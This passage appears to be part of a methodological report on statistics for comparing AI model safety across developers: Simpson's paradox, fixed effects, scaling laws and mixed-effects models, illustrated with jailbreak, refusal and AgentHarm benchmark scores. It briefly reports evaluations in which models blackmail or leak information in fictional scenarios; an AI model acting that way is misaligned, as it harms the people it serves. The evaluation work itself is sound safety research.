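In the first data set, developers with more capable models have much higher refusal rates, perhaps because they can spend more on safety training. Within each developer, however, the refusal rate is two points lower for every extra point of capability. In the second data set, each developer's more capable models refuse far more than its less capable ones, but developers with more capable models have slightly lower refusal rates overall.

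| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group share, capability (*e*_x²) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Between-group share, safety (*e*_y²) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Between-group correlation and its weight | +1, weight 0.944 | −1, weight 0.300 |
| Within-group correlation and its weight | −1, weight 0.031 | +1, weight 0.300 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.91 | 0 |
| Pooled slope | 5.8 | 0 |
| Within-group slope | −2 | 9 |

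In the first data set, the pooled correlation of 0.91 is almost no guide to the correlation within a developer. The within-developer correlation has so little weight that any value of it would give a pooled correlation between 0.91 and 0.98. A company that used the 0.91 to forecast results for its own next model would get the direction wrong.

In the second data set, the two parts have equal weights and opposite signs, so they cancel. The pooled correlation is zero despite a strong relation within developers, where refusal rises by nine points for each point of capability. Controlling for developer can therefore reverse a correlation or reveal one, and the pooled correlation alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

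The pooled slope is a weighted average of the between-group slope and the within-group slope, with weights *e*_x² and 1 − *e*_x². For the first data set, the pooled slope is 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.8.

### Simpson's paradox in language-model data

In Simpson's paradox, a trend disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups. The paradox occurs in research on language models, though the clearest cases are not about safety.

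*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compares a measure of how similarly a model represents two languages with how well its skill at finding names in text transfers from one to the other. Across all 396 combinations of three multilingual models and 132 language pairs, the correlation is −0.18, but within each model it is positive (0.60, 0.37 and 0.51). The pooled correlation is negative because AfriBERTa has the highest average similarity but is the worst of the three models at the task.

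*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) shows that pooled correlations can overstate or understate the association within groups, which here are languages. It relates two statistics about a model's internal representations to the same outcome. For the first, 76% of the variation lies between languages, and the pooled correlation of 0.296 falls to 0.061 after controlling for language. The second varies mostly within languages, and its correlation is −0.009 pooled but −0.127 with the control. Choosing between them by pooled correlation would favor the first, although the second has the stronger correlation after controlling for language.

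### Regression with developer fixed effects

The usual way to control for developer is a regression with fixed effects, which gives each developer its own intercept *a*_d and all of them a common slope *b*. Least squares chooses the values that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *a*_d − *b x*ᵢ)²

For any given slope, the best intercept for a developer is *ȳ*_d − *b x̄*_d, since this makes the developer's errors average zero. Putting that back into the sum gives

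Σ [(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*_d) − *b*(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*_d)]²

This is an ordinary regression on deviations from the developers' averages. Its slope is *b* = *D*_xy/*D*_xx, which is −12/6 = −2 in the first invented data set and 54/6 = 9 in the second. Adding fixed effects therefore gives the same slope as subtracting the developers' averages.

A developer with a single model contributes nothing to this slope, because the model's scores are also the developer's averages and both of its deviations from them are zero. The six models in Gringras's study each come from a different developer, so a fixed-effects slope can't be computed from them. Developers with several models count in proportion to the spread of their models' capability. A company with one tiny model and one very large one can therefore outweigh a company with four models of similar strength.

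Developer intercepts also use up degrees of freedom. Nine models from three developers leave 9 − 3 − 1 = 5 for estimating the slope's standard error. An analyst who subtracts each developer's averages by hand and then runs a standard regression gets the right slope, but the software counts 7 degrees of freedom and reports a standard error about 15% too small.

A more basic limitation is that fixed effects discard every stable difference between developers, including differences that may be the real explanation. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about languages, in a study of how a model's confidence relates to how much it relies on its written reasoning. In the paper's main example, the correlation is −0.97 between languages and −0.01 within them. Across 216 variants of the analysis, the average absolute correlation is 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. The paper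 argues that the between-language and within-language results don't contradict each other, because a cause that acts on a whole language at once, such as a lack of training text, would produce this pattern.

The same reasoning applies to developers. In the earlier example of two companies that refuse 60% and 90% of harmful requests, the fixed-effects slope is zero. This correctly indicates that a more capable model from the same company is no safer, but it does not show that the difference between the companies was an accident.

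### XL-SafetyBench: fixed effects for models and languages

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten leading models and ten countries, each paired with its main language, and reports correlations before and after removing averages. One part of the benchmark has 450 jailbreak prompts per country, many based on local institutions such as South Korea's lump-sum rental deposits. The score is the attack success rate, the percentage of prompts that get an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. The other part has 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a hidden cultural problem, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. The score for this part is the percentage of relevant answers that identify the problem, so higher is better.

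To check whether general language ability explains the results, Choi and colleagues also gave each model 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam, in each language. This produced 100 combinations of model and language. They then removed the model averages and the language averages and computed the correlations again:

| Correlation with Global-MMLU accuracy | All 100 combinations | After removing model and language averages |
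|---|---|---|
| Attack success (lower = safer) | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Cultural sensitivity (higher = better) | +0.84 | +0.23 |

These are fixed effects for models and languages, not for developers. Removing a model's average removes everything that its developer's models have in common, but it also removes the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, which a comparison within OpenAI would use. The second column shows only whether a model that does unusually well in Turkish, given its own general level and the general difficulty of Turkish, is also unusually safe in Turkish. This relation appears to be absent for jailbreaks and is weak for cultural sensitivity.

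The −0.03 also describes only about 6% of the variation in attack success in the published scores, since about 90% lies between models and 4% between languages. This correlation shows that the −0.47 comes from averages, mostly those of the models, but it cannot show whether capability, developer policy or something else about the models is responsible.

#### The same scores grouped by developer

Choi and colleagues do not group their models by developer, but their scores allow it for another correlation, the one between attack success and cultural sensitivity. Over the ten models it is −0.74, meaning that models which resist jailbreaks also tend to notice cultural problems. Three of the seven developers have two models each:

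| Developer | Model | Attack success (%) | Cultural sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 59.2 | 42.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 |

By the formula above, the between-developer correlation is −0.75 with a weight of 0.965, and the within-developer correlation is −0.92 with a weight of 0.025. The −0.92 rests on three pairs of models and is not worth much. The weights are more informative. If the within-developer correlation had been +1, the pooled figure would still have been −0.70. As in the first invented data set, the pooled correlation describes differences between companies and is practically silent about differences within them. (The other four developers have one model each, which makes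 the within-developer weight smaller than it would be in a fuller sample.)

The between-developer part is fragile. Choi and colleagues found that the correlation shrinks to −0.27 and is no longer statistically significant when they leave out the three open-weight models. They attribute this to those models' wide range of attack success. However, these are the only models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba in the main comparison, so excluding them also removes three of the seven developers. The data cannot show whether the correlation shrinks because of the models' range of attack success or because of the loss of those developers.

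### Qwen and Gemma at several sizes

Series of models that differ mainly in size allow a more direct comparison within a family. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tested two such series, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3. One language model plays a user with a risky request over five turns, the tested model responds, and another language model grades the conversation by severity. Each score is the average of ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. The scenarios come in four Norwegian and three English packs.

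| Model | Norwegian average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 23 | 68 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 60 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44 | 22 |

In both families, the 27B model scores well above the 4B model, but in English the gap between families is much larger than the gap between sizes. In the pack on system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer or customer gives a model), Qwen leads by 74 points at 4B and 76 at 27B. Gautam and colleagues interpret this near-constant gap as a difference in overall behaviour rather than an effect of scale.

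The English scores are a real example of the pattern in the second invented data set. The pooled correlation between log size and safety across these six models is only 0.15, because the 59-point gap between the family averages obscures the trend within each family. The within-family correlation is 0.90, and the fixed-effects slope is about 5.5 points for each doubling of size. In Norwegian, where the family averages are closer together, the pooled correlation is 0.91 and the within-family correlation is 0.98. These are rough calculations from six rounded scores, and Gautam and colleagues do not report them.

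A fourth Qwen model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, fits less well. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion at a time, and its averages of 57 and 78 are below those of the 27B model. The calculation above leaves it out because it could count as large or small, depending on the definition of size.

Gautam and colleagues write that the patterns "do not license cross-family safety claims", because another judge or another set of scenarios would shift the scores. This caution seems justified, since the judge was itself a Qwen3.5 model and language models that act as judges are known to favour text like their own. If the judge gave every Qwen model the same bonus, the bonus would go into the family's intercept and leave a fixed-effects slope unchanged, but it would fully affect the comparison of Qwen with Gemma.

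A single slope can also hide a trend that levels off. In a separate Norwegian test, Gautam and colleagues compared Gemma 3 with Borealis, which they treat as part of the same family for this purpose, at four sizes and with a larger Qwen judge:

| Size | Borealis | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| 12B | 42.3 | 35.3 |
| 27B | 43.7 | 37.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes before 12B. From 12B to 27B, Borealis gains 1.4 points, less than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Scores on the healthcare and safety scenarios stop improving, while those on the language and public-sector scenarios keep improving. Gautam and colleagues therefore reject a simple rule that larger models are safer.

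The direction does not always hold in other families either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models from 14 families on five benchmark suites and found no consistent trend with size. On BBQ, accuracy rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family. On AirBench, which tests compliance with rules drawn from regulations and company policies, the two smaller GPT-2 models scored as safer than the two larger ones. With so few models per family, many families must have only one or two members, so a fixed-effects slope from this sample would depend heavily on the few families with more models.

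### Studies that report both correlations

Few published safety studies seem to report both a pooled and a within-developer correlation for the same models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, measuring 41 models from 12 organisations. Its capability score averages MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It uses two safety scores, and higher is safer on both. One is the share of 100 decisions in fictional scenarios in which the model avoids blackmail or leaking information. The other is safety on 50 forbidden prompts, averaged over three jailbreak templates.

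| Rank correlation of capability with safety | Pooled | Average within organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 |

The second column averages the separate correlations of the six organisations with at least four models, weighted by their number of models. This is not quite the formula's *r*_within, which gives more weight to organisations whose models vary more. The averages are close to the pooled figures, so a reader could easily conclude that grouping makes little difference here.

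Wang and colleagues describe the slopes within organisations as large, but some are positive and others negative, which the averages conceal. They also found that organisations differ considerably in safety at a given level of capability. Among the seven organisations with at least three models, after the safety ranks are adjusted for capability, the organisation accounts for 34% of the remaining variation in the blackmail score and 57% in the jailbreak score. Leaving out one organisation at a time gives a range of 27% to 39% for blackmail and 41% to 69% for jailbreaks.

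Wang and colleagues avoid calling these results causal. Exam questions may miss abilities that matter for acting as an agent, each organisation supplies few models, and some organisations' models cover only a narrow range of capability.

The pooled correlation for blackmail also depends on which models are in the sample. It was about −0.44 among the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested first and +0.07 among 19 that they added later. To check whether a different mix of organisations could explain the change, they drew subsets of the larger sample with the original mix. The typical correlation was still only −0.17, so the mix alone does not explain the change, although the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no real change.

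#### Opposite slopes on AgentHarm

Another of their tests shows what correlations of both signs look like in practice. AgentHarm gives a model tools and asks it to carry out harmful tasks in several steps. Its safety score is 1 minus the share of each task that the model completes, on average. Wang and colleagues list this score for 18 models from eight developers, next to the GPQA result that each developer had published. The correlations below are calculated from that list:

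| Models | Number | Correlation of GPQA with AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | +0.16 |
| Within developers | 14 in four developers | +0.28 |
| OpenAI only | 6 | +0.97 |
| Meta only | 3 | −0.78 |
| Mistral only | 3 | −0.75 |

The six OpenAI models come in the same order on both tests, from GPT-4o mini at the bottom to o3-mini at the top. If the scores were unrelated, this would happen by chance one time in 720. Meta's three models come in opposite orders on the two tests, but this is much weaker evidence because it would happen by chance one time in six. Part of Meta's pattern may arise because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so less capable models can score as safer. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest GPQA score of the three and the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models.

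(The other two models in the within-developer row are Amazon's. The four remaining developers have one model each and contribute nothing.)

A fixed-effects regression on these data gives a slope of about +0.4 points of safety, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each point on GPQA. The separate slopes are about +1.2 for OpenAI, −1.9 for Meta and −0.6 for Mistral. The common slope is positive mainly because OpenAI's models account for 71% of the within-developer spread in GPQA, and it fits none of the three companies well.

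#### A case in which the developers agree

Fixed effects are more convincing when separate developers show the same pattern. For example, in *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast a range of likely values for quantities whose fast growth might suddenly stop, such as the number of people who catch a disease. More capable models made worse forecasts at long horizons because they extended the growth too confidently. In the main test, on a simulated strategy game, the pooled rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42 across 28 models.

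Merrill and colleagues recognised that they could not identify the cause from this figure, since more capable models also differ in release date, architecture and their provider's training practices. The result remained when they added provider fixed effects and dropped one provider at a time. It also appeared separately among OpenAI's ten models (*p* = 0.008) and among Anthropic's. They then compared Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, with and without post-training, on simulated epidemics. Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse.

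## Family-specific terms in scaling laws

A fixed-effects regression takes each model's capability score as given, whereas scaling laws predict performance from the resources used to train a model, chiefly computation. Some families get far more capability than others from the same computation, so these laws usually need family-specific terms. Family can also affect safety scores among equally capable models, because developers may train their models to refuse different requests. The scaling laws described here were built for capability benchmarks and mostly leave out this second effect.

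### From compute to capability to score

The traditional scaling law covers one family at a time. Let *E* be a model's error and *C* its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. Then

log *E* ≈ *β*_f log *C* + *α*_f

where the subscript *f* marks values that belong to one family. Open families typically come in three to five sizes, so each line has only three to five points, and it applies to no other family.

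*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed a three-part scaling law that draws on all public models at once, without training new ones.

1. Benchmark scores reduce to a few capability dimensions. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, the method behind Ren and colleagues' capability score. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Each model *m* then has a short list of numbers, *S*_m, which describes its general ability, its reasoning and its programming.
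2. Within a family, capability grows in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: *S*_m = *θ*_f log *C*_m + *ν*_f. The slope *θ*_f and the level *ν*_f together describe the family's compute efficiency.
3. A score on some further task depends on capability through a logistic curve: logit(score) = *β*·*S*_m + *α*. The logit of a proportion *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Here *β* and *α* have no subscript *f*, because all families share them.

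For families with a consistent training recipe and comparable compute figures, the straight line in part 2 fits the first component with an *R*² above 0.9. This fit is weaker evidence for the shortest series, because three points with no real relation would reach 0.9 about one time in five. Of the 21 families, 11 have three models or fewer. BLOOM, with five models, and StarCoder, with four, are better evidence. The families are also not independent of each other, since Meta made six of them, which include 25 of the 77 models.

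Ruan and colleagues gave part 3 a more demanding test by fitting their curves to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicting the results of the other 30. On tasks such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, predictions from *S* were much more accurate than predictions from compute. Ruan and colleagues also forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker chat models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, but part 3 works without it because *S* is calculated directly from a model's benchmark results.

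### Llama-2-equivalent compute

Compute efficiency is easier to grasp when expressed as an exchange rate. For a reference family *f*, Ruan and colleagues calculate how much compute a model from that family would need to match model *m*. They call this *m*'s *f*-equivalent compute. If *P*_m = *β*·*S*_m + *α* is the model's predicted position on the logit scale, and the reference family follows the line *P* = *w*_f log *C* + *b*_f, then

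log(equivalent compute) = (*P*_m − *b*_f) / *w*_f

The reference family is Llama-2. This simplified example uses the MMLU score in place of *P*. Llama-2 70B used exactly ten times the compute of Llama-2 7B and scored 26.0 points higher, so *w* is 26.0 points per tenfold increase in compute. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 14.1 points higher than Llama-2 7B. In the Llama-2 family, that gain corresponds to 0.54 of a tenfold increase, or about 3.5 times the compute of Llama-2 7B.

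| Model | Actual compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU (%) | Llama-2-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 43.8 | 84 |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 69.8 | 840 |
| Phi-2 | 23 | 57.9 | about 290 |
| Falcon 180B | 3,780 | 69.6 | about 820 |

By this measure, Phi-2 performs like a Llama-2 model with 13 times its compute, while Falcon 180B performs like one with less than a quarter of its own. Ruan and colleagues also found the Phi family to be an outlier. They suggest that the comparison overstates Phi's compute efficiency because Phi was trained partly on text generated by other models, and the total leaves out the compute used to generate it.

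### The missing family term

Substituting part 2 into part 3 gives logit(score) = *β*·(*θ*_f log *C* + *ν*_f) + *α*. The family-specific terms appear only inside the brackets, which give the model's capability *S*, so family affects the score only through capability. Two models with the same *S* should therefore get the same score on any further task, whoever made them.

This is a reasonable starting point for arithmetic or programming. For a refusal benchmark it would mean that a company's policy on harmful requests has no influence except through the model's general ability, which is hard to believe. The natural alternative adds an intercept for each family:

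logit(score) = *β*·*S*_m + *α* + *δ*_f

Here *δ*_f is the direct effect of family *f*, or how much higher or lower its models score than others of equal capability. These are fixed effects on a logit scale, and several capability dimensions replace the single score. The data determine only the differences between the families' effects, so the analyst has to set one *δ*_f to zero or make them average zero.

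To test whether all the *δ*_f are zero, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Compute *S* without the safety benchmark in question. If that benchmark helps to define capability, part of the direct effect disappears into *S*. (Ruan and colleagues left GSM8K out of *S* when predicting results on GSM8K, for the same kind of reason.)
2. Fit the equation with a single intercept and again with one for each family, and record the two sums of squared errors, *Q*₀ and *Q*₁.
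3. For *n* models, *G* families and *K* capability dimensions, calculate *F* = [(*Q*₀ − *Q*₁)/(*G* − 1)] / [*Q*₁/(*n* − *G* − *K*)]. A value well above 1 suggests direct family effects.
4. As a check, leave out one model at a time and predict its score with and without the *δ*_f that its siblings imply. A real family effect should improve these predictions.

A family with one model adds nothing to this test, just as it adds nothing to a fixed-effects slope. The test has little power when families barely overlap in capability, because a difference between them could reflect either *β* or *δ*_f. If several families come from one developer, the number of independent comparisons is smaller than *G* − 1.

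### A trial on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the only one of the eight benchmarks that is also among Ren and colleagues' safety tests. The published table lists every model's scores, which is enough for a small version of the test, though Ruan and colleagues do not perform one. Such a version can compare the four models in Meta's first LLaMA family with the seven in Alibaba's Qwen1.5, all of them base models. LLaMA 65B and Qwen1.5 7B have similar MMLU scores (63.9% and 62.0%) but score 43.4% and 51.1% on TruthfulQA.

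| Capability measure | Qwen1.5's advantage (logits) | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU only | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| MMLU and HumanEval (programming) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With MMLU as the only measure of capability, Qwen1.5 has a clear direct advantage in truthfulness, worth about five percentage points for a model near 50%. Adding the programming benchmark HumanEval halves this advantage, and the remainder could easily be chance. Qwen1.5 models score much higher on HumanEval than LLaMA models with similar MMLU scores, so part of the apparent family effect was a difference in capability that MMLU didn't measure. Programming ability may be a proxy for something else that improved between the two families, such as the quality of the training text. With only eleven models, neither result deserves much weight, but the example shows how strongly *δ*_f depends on which benchmarks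 go into *S*.

The assumed shape of the scaling curve also affects the family terms. In the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fall from 47.5% for the smallest model to 33.0% for the largest, whereas in Qwen1.5 they rise from 38.3% to 59.6%. The Pythia models all score close to the guessing rate on MMLU. Perhaps models first learn popular misconceptions and only later learn enough to reject them. In that case, a single family could show both trends if it covered a wide enough range. A curve that can only rise or only fall would fit this pattern poorly, and the misfit would appear as spurious family effects.

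#### When post-training differs

Any direct effect among base models must come from pretraining or from the measurement. Among chat models the differences can be larger. Ruan and colleagues also list these figures:

| Model | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.1 | 73.4 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.0 | 47 |
| Claude 2 | 78.5 | 69 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 59 |

Claude 2 scores ten points higher than GPT-4 on TruthfulQA despite a lower MMLU score. Anthropic's post-training could explain the gap, but these results come from the companies' own publications, and the companies may have run the test differently. A difference in procedure that affects all of one company's models is indistinguishable from a non-zero *δ*_f.

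Models that share a base model give cleaner evidence. Developers outside Meta fine-tuned both Vicuna 13B v1.5 and OpenChat 13B v3.2 from Llama-2 13B. The two models score almost the same on MMLU (56.2% and 56.7%), but Vicuna scores 51.1% on TruthfulQA and OpenChat 44.5%. Because they share the same pretraining, this gap must come from what happened after pretraining or from chance. An analyst who grouped both models under Llama-2 would treat the gap as noise within a family, but grouping them by developer would show it as a direct effect.

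Even then, *δ*_f captures only part of the effect of post-training. Chat training can also change a model's benchmark results and therefore *S*, and *β*·*S* includes that part of the effect.

### A developer inside the capability dimensions

The test assumes that capability and developer are at least conceptually separate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives some reason to doubt this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a principal component analysis of benchmark results and found one large component for general capability. It compared the sizes of the other components with those of components from random data of the same shape. Only the second component came close to standing out from the random ones, and Epoch AI rates it "borderline significant". It describes the pattern as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and possibly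 bad at mathematics too. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

Suppose an analyst includes this component in *S* and tests for a direct Anthropic effect on a refusal benchmark. If Claude models score high on the component and also refuse more, *β* can absorb much of the difference and leave *δ* for Anthropic near zero. The analyst might then conclude that Anthropic's training has no direct effect on refusal, even though *β* includes that effect. If the analyst leaves the component out, *δ* absorbs any real influence of agentic skill on the safety score. No statistical test can determine which version is right, so it makes sense to report both.

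The evidence for the component itself is modest. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with its general capability index, which leaves fairly little variation for other dimensions to explain. A high correlation is expected, though, because the index uses those same benchmarks. Epoch AI also cautions that such correlations come from few observations and depend on which models have scores on which benchmarks.

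### Shared slopes and family levels

Part 2 of the observational law gives each family its own slope *θ*_f as well as its own level *ν*_f, so results from one model are not enough to predict those of larger models in the same family. Two later approaches give every family the same slopes and let only the levels differ.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, call their version skills scaling laws. A model from family *i*, with *s* parameters and *t* tokens (pieces of words) of training text, has this level of skill *k*:

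*θ*_ik = *α*_ik + *β*_k1 log *s* + *β*_k2 log *t* + *β*_k3 log *s* log *t*

Only the intercept *α*_ik varies by family. All families share the slopes and the loadings that connect skills to benchmarks. Because size and training text are separate terms, a skill can depend more on one than on the other. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret *α*_ik as the family's efficiency, and note that it absorbs everything else the family's models share, including data quality and post-training.

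To predict a large model in a new family, they estimate the family's intercepts from its smallest model and then apply the common slopes. Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 0.9 units of a skill, an average family's 7B model is at 0, and the new family's 7B model is at 1.0. The new family's 70B model should then reach 1.9 if it is trained on the same amount of text.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same equation for skills but treats the family intercepts as draws from a common normal distribution. One model's results now give a range of plausible intercepts for its family, pulled towards the average across families. If the intercepts have a variance of 1 across families and the 7B model's measured skill has an error variance of 0.25, the best guess for the new family's intercept is 0.8 instead of 1.0, and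 the forecast for the 70B model is 1.7. The method also gives prediction intervals, which Cai and colleagues tested on six held-back models while keeping smaller models from the same families in the data. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the real scores, though they were wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning.

| Law | Specific to each family | Shared by all families | Forecast for a larger model in a new family |
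|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional compute law | Slope and intercept | Nothing | Needs several smaller models |
| Ruan and colleagues | Slope and level of capability against compute | Curve from capability to score | Needs several smaller models, or the larger model's own benchmark results |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Level of each skill | Slopes, loadings and curves | One smaller model sets the levels |
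| Cai and colleagues | Level of each skill, drawn from a distribution | Slopes, loadings, curves and the distribution | One smaller model updates the levels, with a prediction interval |

Cai and colleagues' data include 216 models from 146 families on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of fewer than 1.5 models per family. Both papers count base and chat versions as separate families, which partly explains why there are so many families. The statistical theory behind the intervals relies on having many families, not many models in each.

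#### Is there room for a direct effect?

Neither approach has a *δ*_f, so a family can do unusually well on one benchmark only by being better at a skill that the benchmark draws on. Maia Polo and colleagues compare Sloth with a variant that has as many skills as benchmarks, which amounts to a separate family intercept for each benchmark. Sloth's errors were similar or smaller. This suggests that direct family effects are not needed to forecast the twelve leaderboard benchmarks. The test is lenient, though, because separate intercepts are hard to estimate from one small model and might not help even if the effects were real. The twelve benchmarks include TruthfulQA but no test of refusal.

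Post-training nevertheless clearly affects the family levels. Cai and colleagues found that Yi-1.5 and its chat version differed mainly in instruction following and only minimally in the other three skills. TruthfulQA is strongly associated with instruction following. The slopes for size and training text are lower for this skill than for the others, although its interaction term is the largest, so size matters more for models with more training text. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower slopes to the skill's origin in post-training. If that explanation is right, much of the high pooled correlation between TruthfulQA and capability may come from developers improving both pretraining and post-training.

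Adding half a dozen refusal benchmarks to such a model would probably produce a refusal skill, similar to the safety dimension Ai2 found in its 100 models. Each family's level of that skill would then take the place of *δ*_f. Whether a family affects refusal "directly" therefore depends partly on whether the analyst counts refusal as one of the skills. A more useful quantity is how much families differ in refusal when their other skills are equal.

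### How noisy the fits are

Common slopes are an approximation. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) gathered training records from 485 models in more than 40 families, estimated over 1,000 scaling laws, and found that the parameters often differ greatly between families. These laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than benchmark scores.

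Borrowing the size parameters from another family worked very well in some cases. For OLMo, a family from Ai2, records from a 1B model predicted the 7B model's loss to within 1%. For Meta's OPT, the prediction for the 175B model was off by 15% when it started from the 30B model and by 37% when it started from the smallest of the three models tried.

Estimating a family's own slope avoids this error but requires more models. The best laws had errors of about 4%, roughly as much as results can change when the same model is retrained from another random start. A single unusual model, such as Pythia 2.8B, could make a fit inaccurate, and cross-validation did not reveal which model caused the problem. Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet", but most of the families in the previous sections have fewer.

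Safety scores are likely to be harder to fit than loss. Loss is an average over very many predictions, whereas a refusal rate may come from a few hundred prompts. A developer can also change its refusal policy between two model sizes in the same family. Even for capability benchmarks, a longer series of models does not guarantee a good forecast. Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from compute within individual families, and two of the longest series in their sample, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

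## Mixed-effects models for safety scores

Most developers have too few models for a reliable separate slope, but a single common slope may fit none of them, as happened with the AgentHarm scores. A mixed-effects model compromises between these two options. It estimates how much developers differ from one another and uses that estimate to weight each developer's own results.

### A random intercept for each developer

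With *x* for capability and *y* for a safety score where higher is safer, the simplest version is

*y*ᵢ = *μ* + *b x*ᵢ + *a*_d + *e*ᵢ

A fixed-effects regression also has an intercept for each developer, and estimates each one separately. The mixed model instead treats the intercepts *a*_d as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *τ*². It estimates *τ*² together with *μ*, *b* and *σ*², the variance of *e*ᵢ.

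Because the equation includes capability, *τ*² measures how much developers differ in safety at the same level of capability. The ICC calculated from *τ*² and *σ*² can therefore be higher or lower than the ICC of the raw scores.

#### Partial pooling

To estimate the intercept of a developer with *n* models, the mixed model takes the average distance of those models from the common line and multiplies it by

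*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. At *w* = 1 each developer's estimate rests on its own models alone, and at *w* = 0 every developer gets the overall average. Suppose that the ICC is 0.5, that models of a certain capability refuse 70% of harmful requests on average, and that one developer's models of that capability refuse 90%:

| Models from this developer | *w* | Estimated refusal rate for the developer |
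|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 85% |
| 36 | 0.97 | 89.5% |

If a developer has only one model and it scores high, that model might just be unusual, so the developer's estimate moves halfway back to the average. Cai and colleagues use the same calculation to forecast new families, which is how a measured skill of 1.0 became an estimate of 0.8.

The weight also depends on the benchmark. With the rough ICCs from Bosnjakovic's data, a developer with three models would have a weight of 0.92 on Moral Sycophancy but 0.53 on False Balance. Meta's poor average on False Balance, which came from one small Llama model, would move about halfway to the overall average.

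Shrinkage makes sense if the analyst has no prior reason to expect one developer to differ from the rest. It is less appropriate, for example, for a company that sells deliberately unrestricted models. A normal distribution of developer effects also fits poorly when one developer is far from the others. In *XL-SafetyBench*, partial pooling would raise the estimate of Anthropic's very low attack success rate, even though its two models agree closely.

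### Families within developers, and slopes that vary

Two Llama-3 models probably resemble each other more than either resembles a Llama-2 model. A second random intercept, *g*_f, allows for this:

*y*ᵢ = *μ* + *b x*ᵢ + *a*_d + *g*_f + *e*ᵢ

Here *g*_f is the difference between a family and its developer's usual level, and its variance *ω*² measures how much one developer's families differ. The residual variance *σ*² now covers only differences between models in the same family. If *τ*², *ω*² and *σ*² make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the total variance, the expected correlation is 0.6 between two models from the same family and 0.3 between two models from different families of the same developer.

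Only developers with at least two model families help separate *τ*² from *ω*². All eight of Alibaba's chat models in *Safetywashing* belong to Qwen1.5, so their scores can't be used to distinguish a developer effect from a family effect.

Fine-tuned models don't fully fit this hierarchy. For example, Vicuna and OpenChat both descend from a Meta model but come from other developers. An analyst can give such models one random intercept for the base model and another for the organisation that fine-tuned it. Hardy and colleagues take a similar approach, with separate terms for architecture and contributor.

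To let the effect of capability differ between companies, the analyst adds a random slope *v*_d:

*y*ᵢ = *μ* + (*b* + *v*_d) *x*ᵢ + *a*_d + *g*_f + *e*ᵢ

Now *b* is the average slope, and the variance of *v*_d measures how much developers' slopes differ. Reporting both is more useful than reporting the average alone. For example, if the average slope is 2 points of safety per unit of capability and the standard deviation of the slopes is 3, about a quarter of developers have a negative slope.

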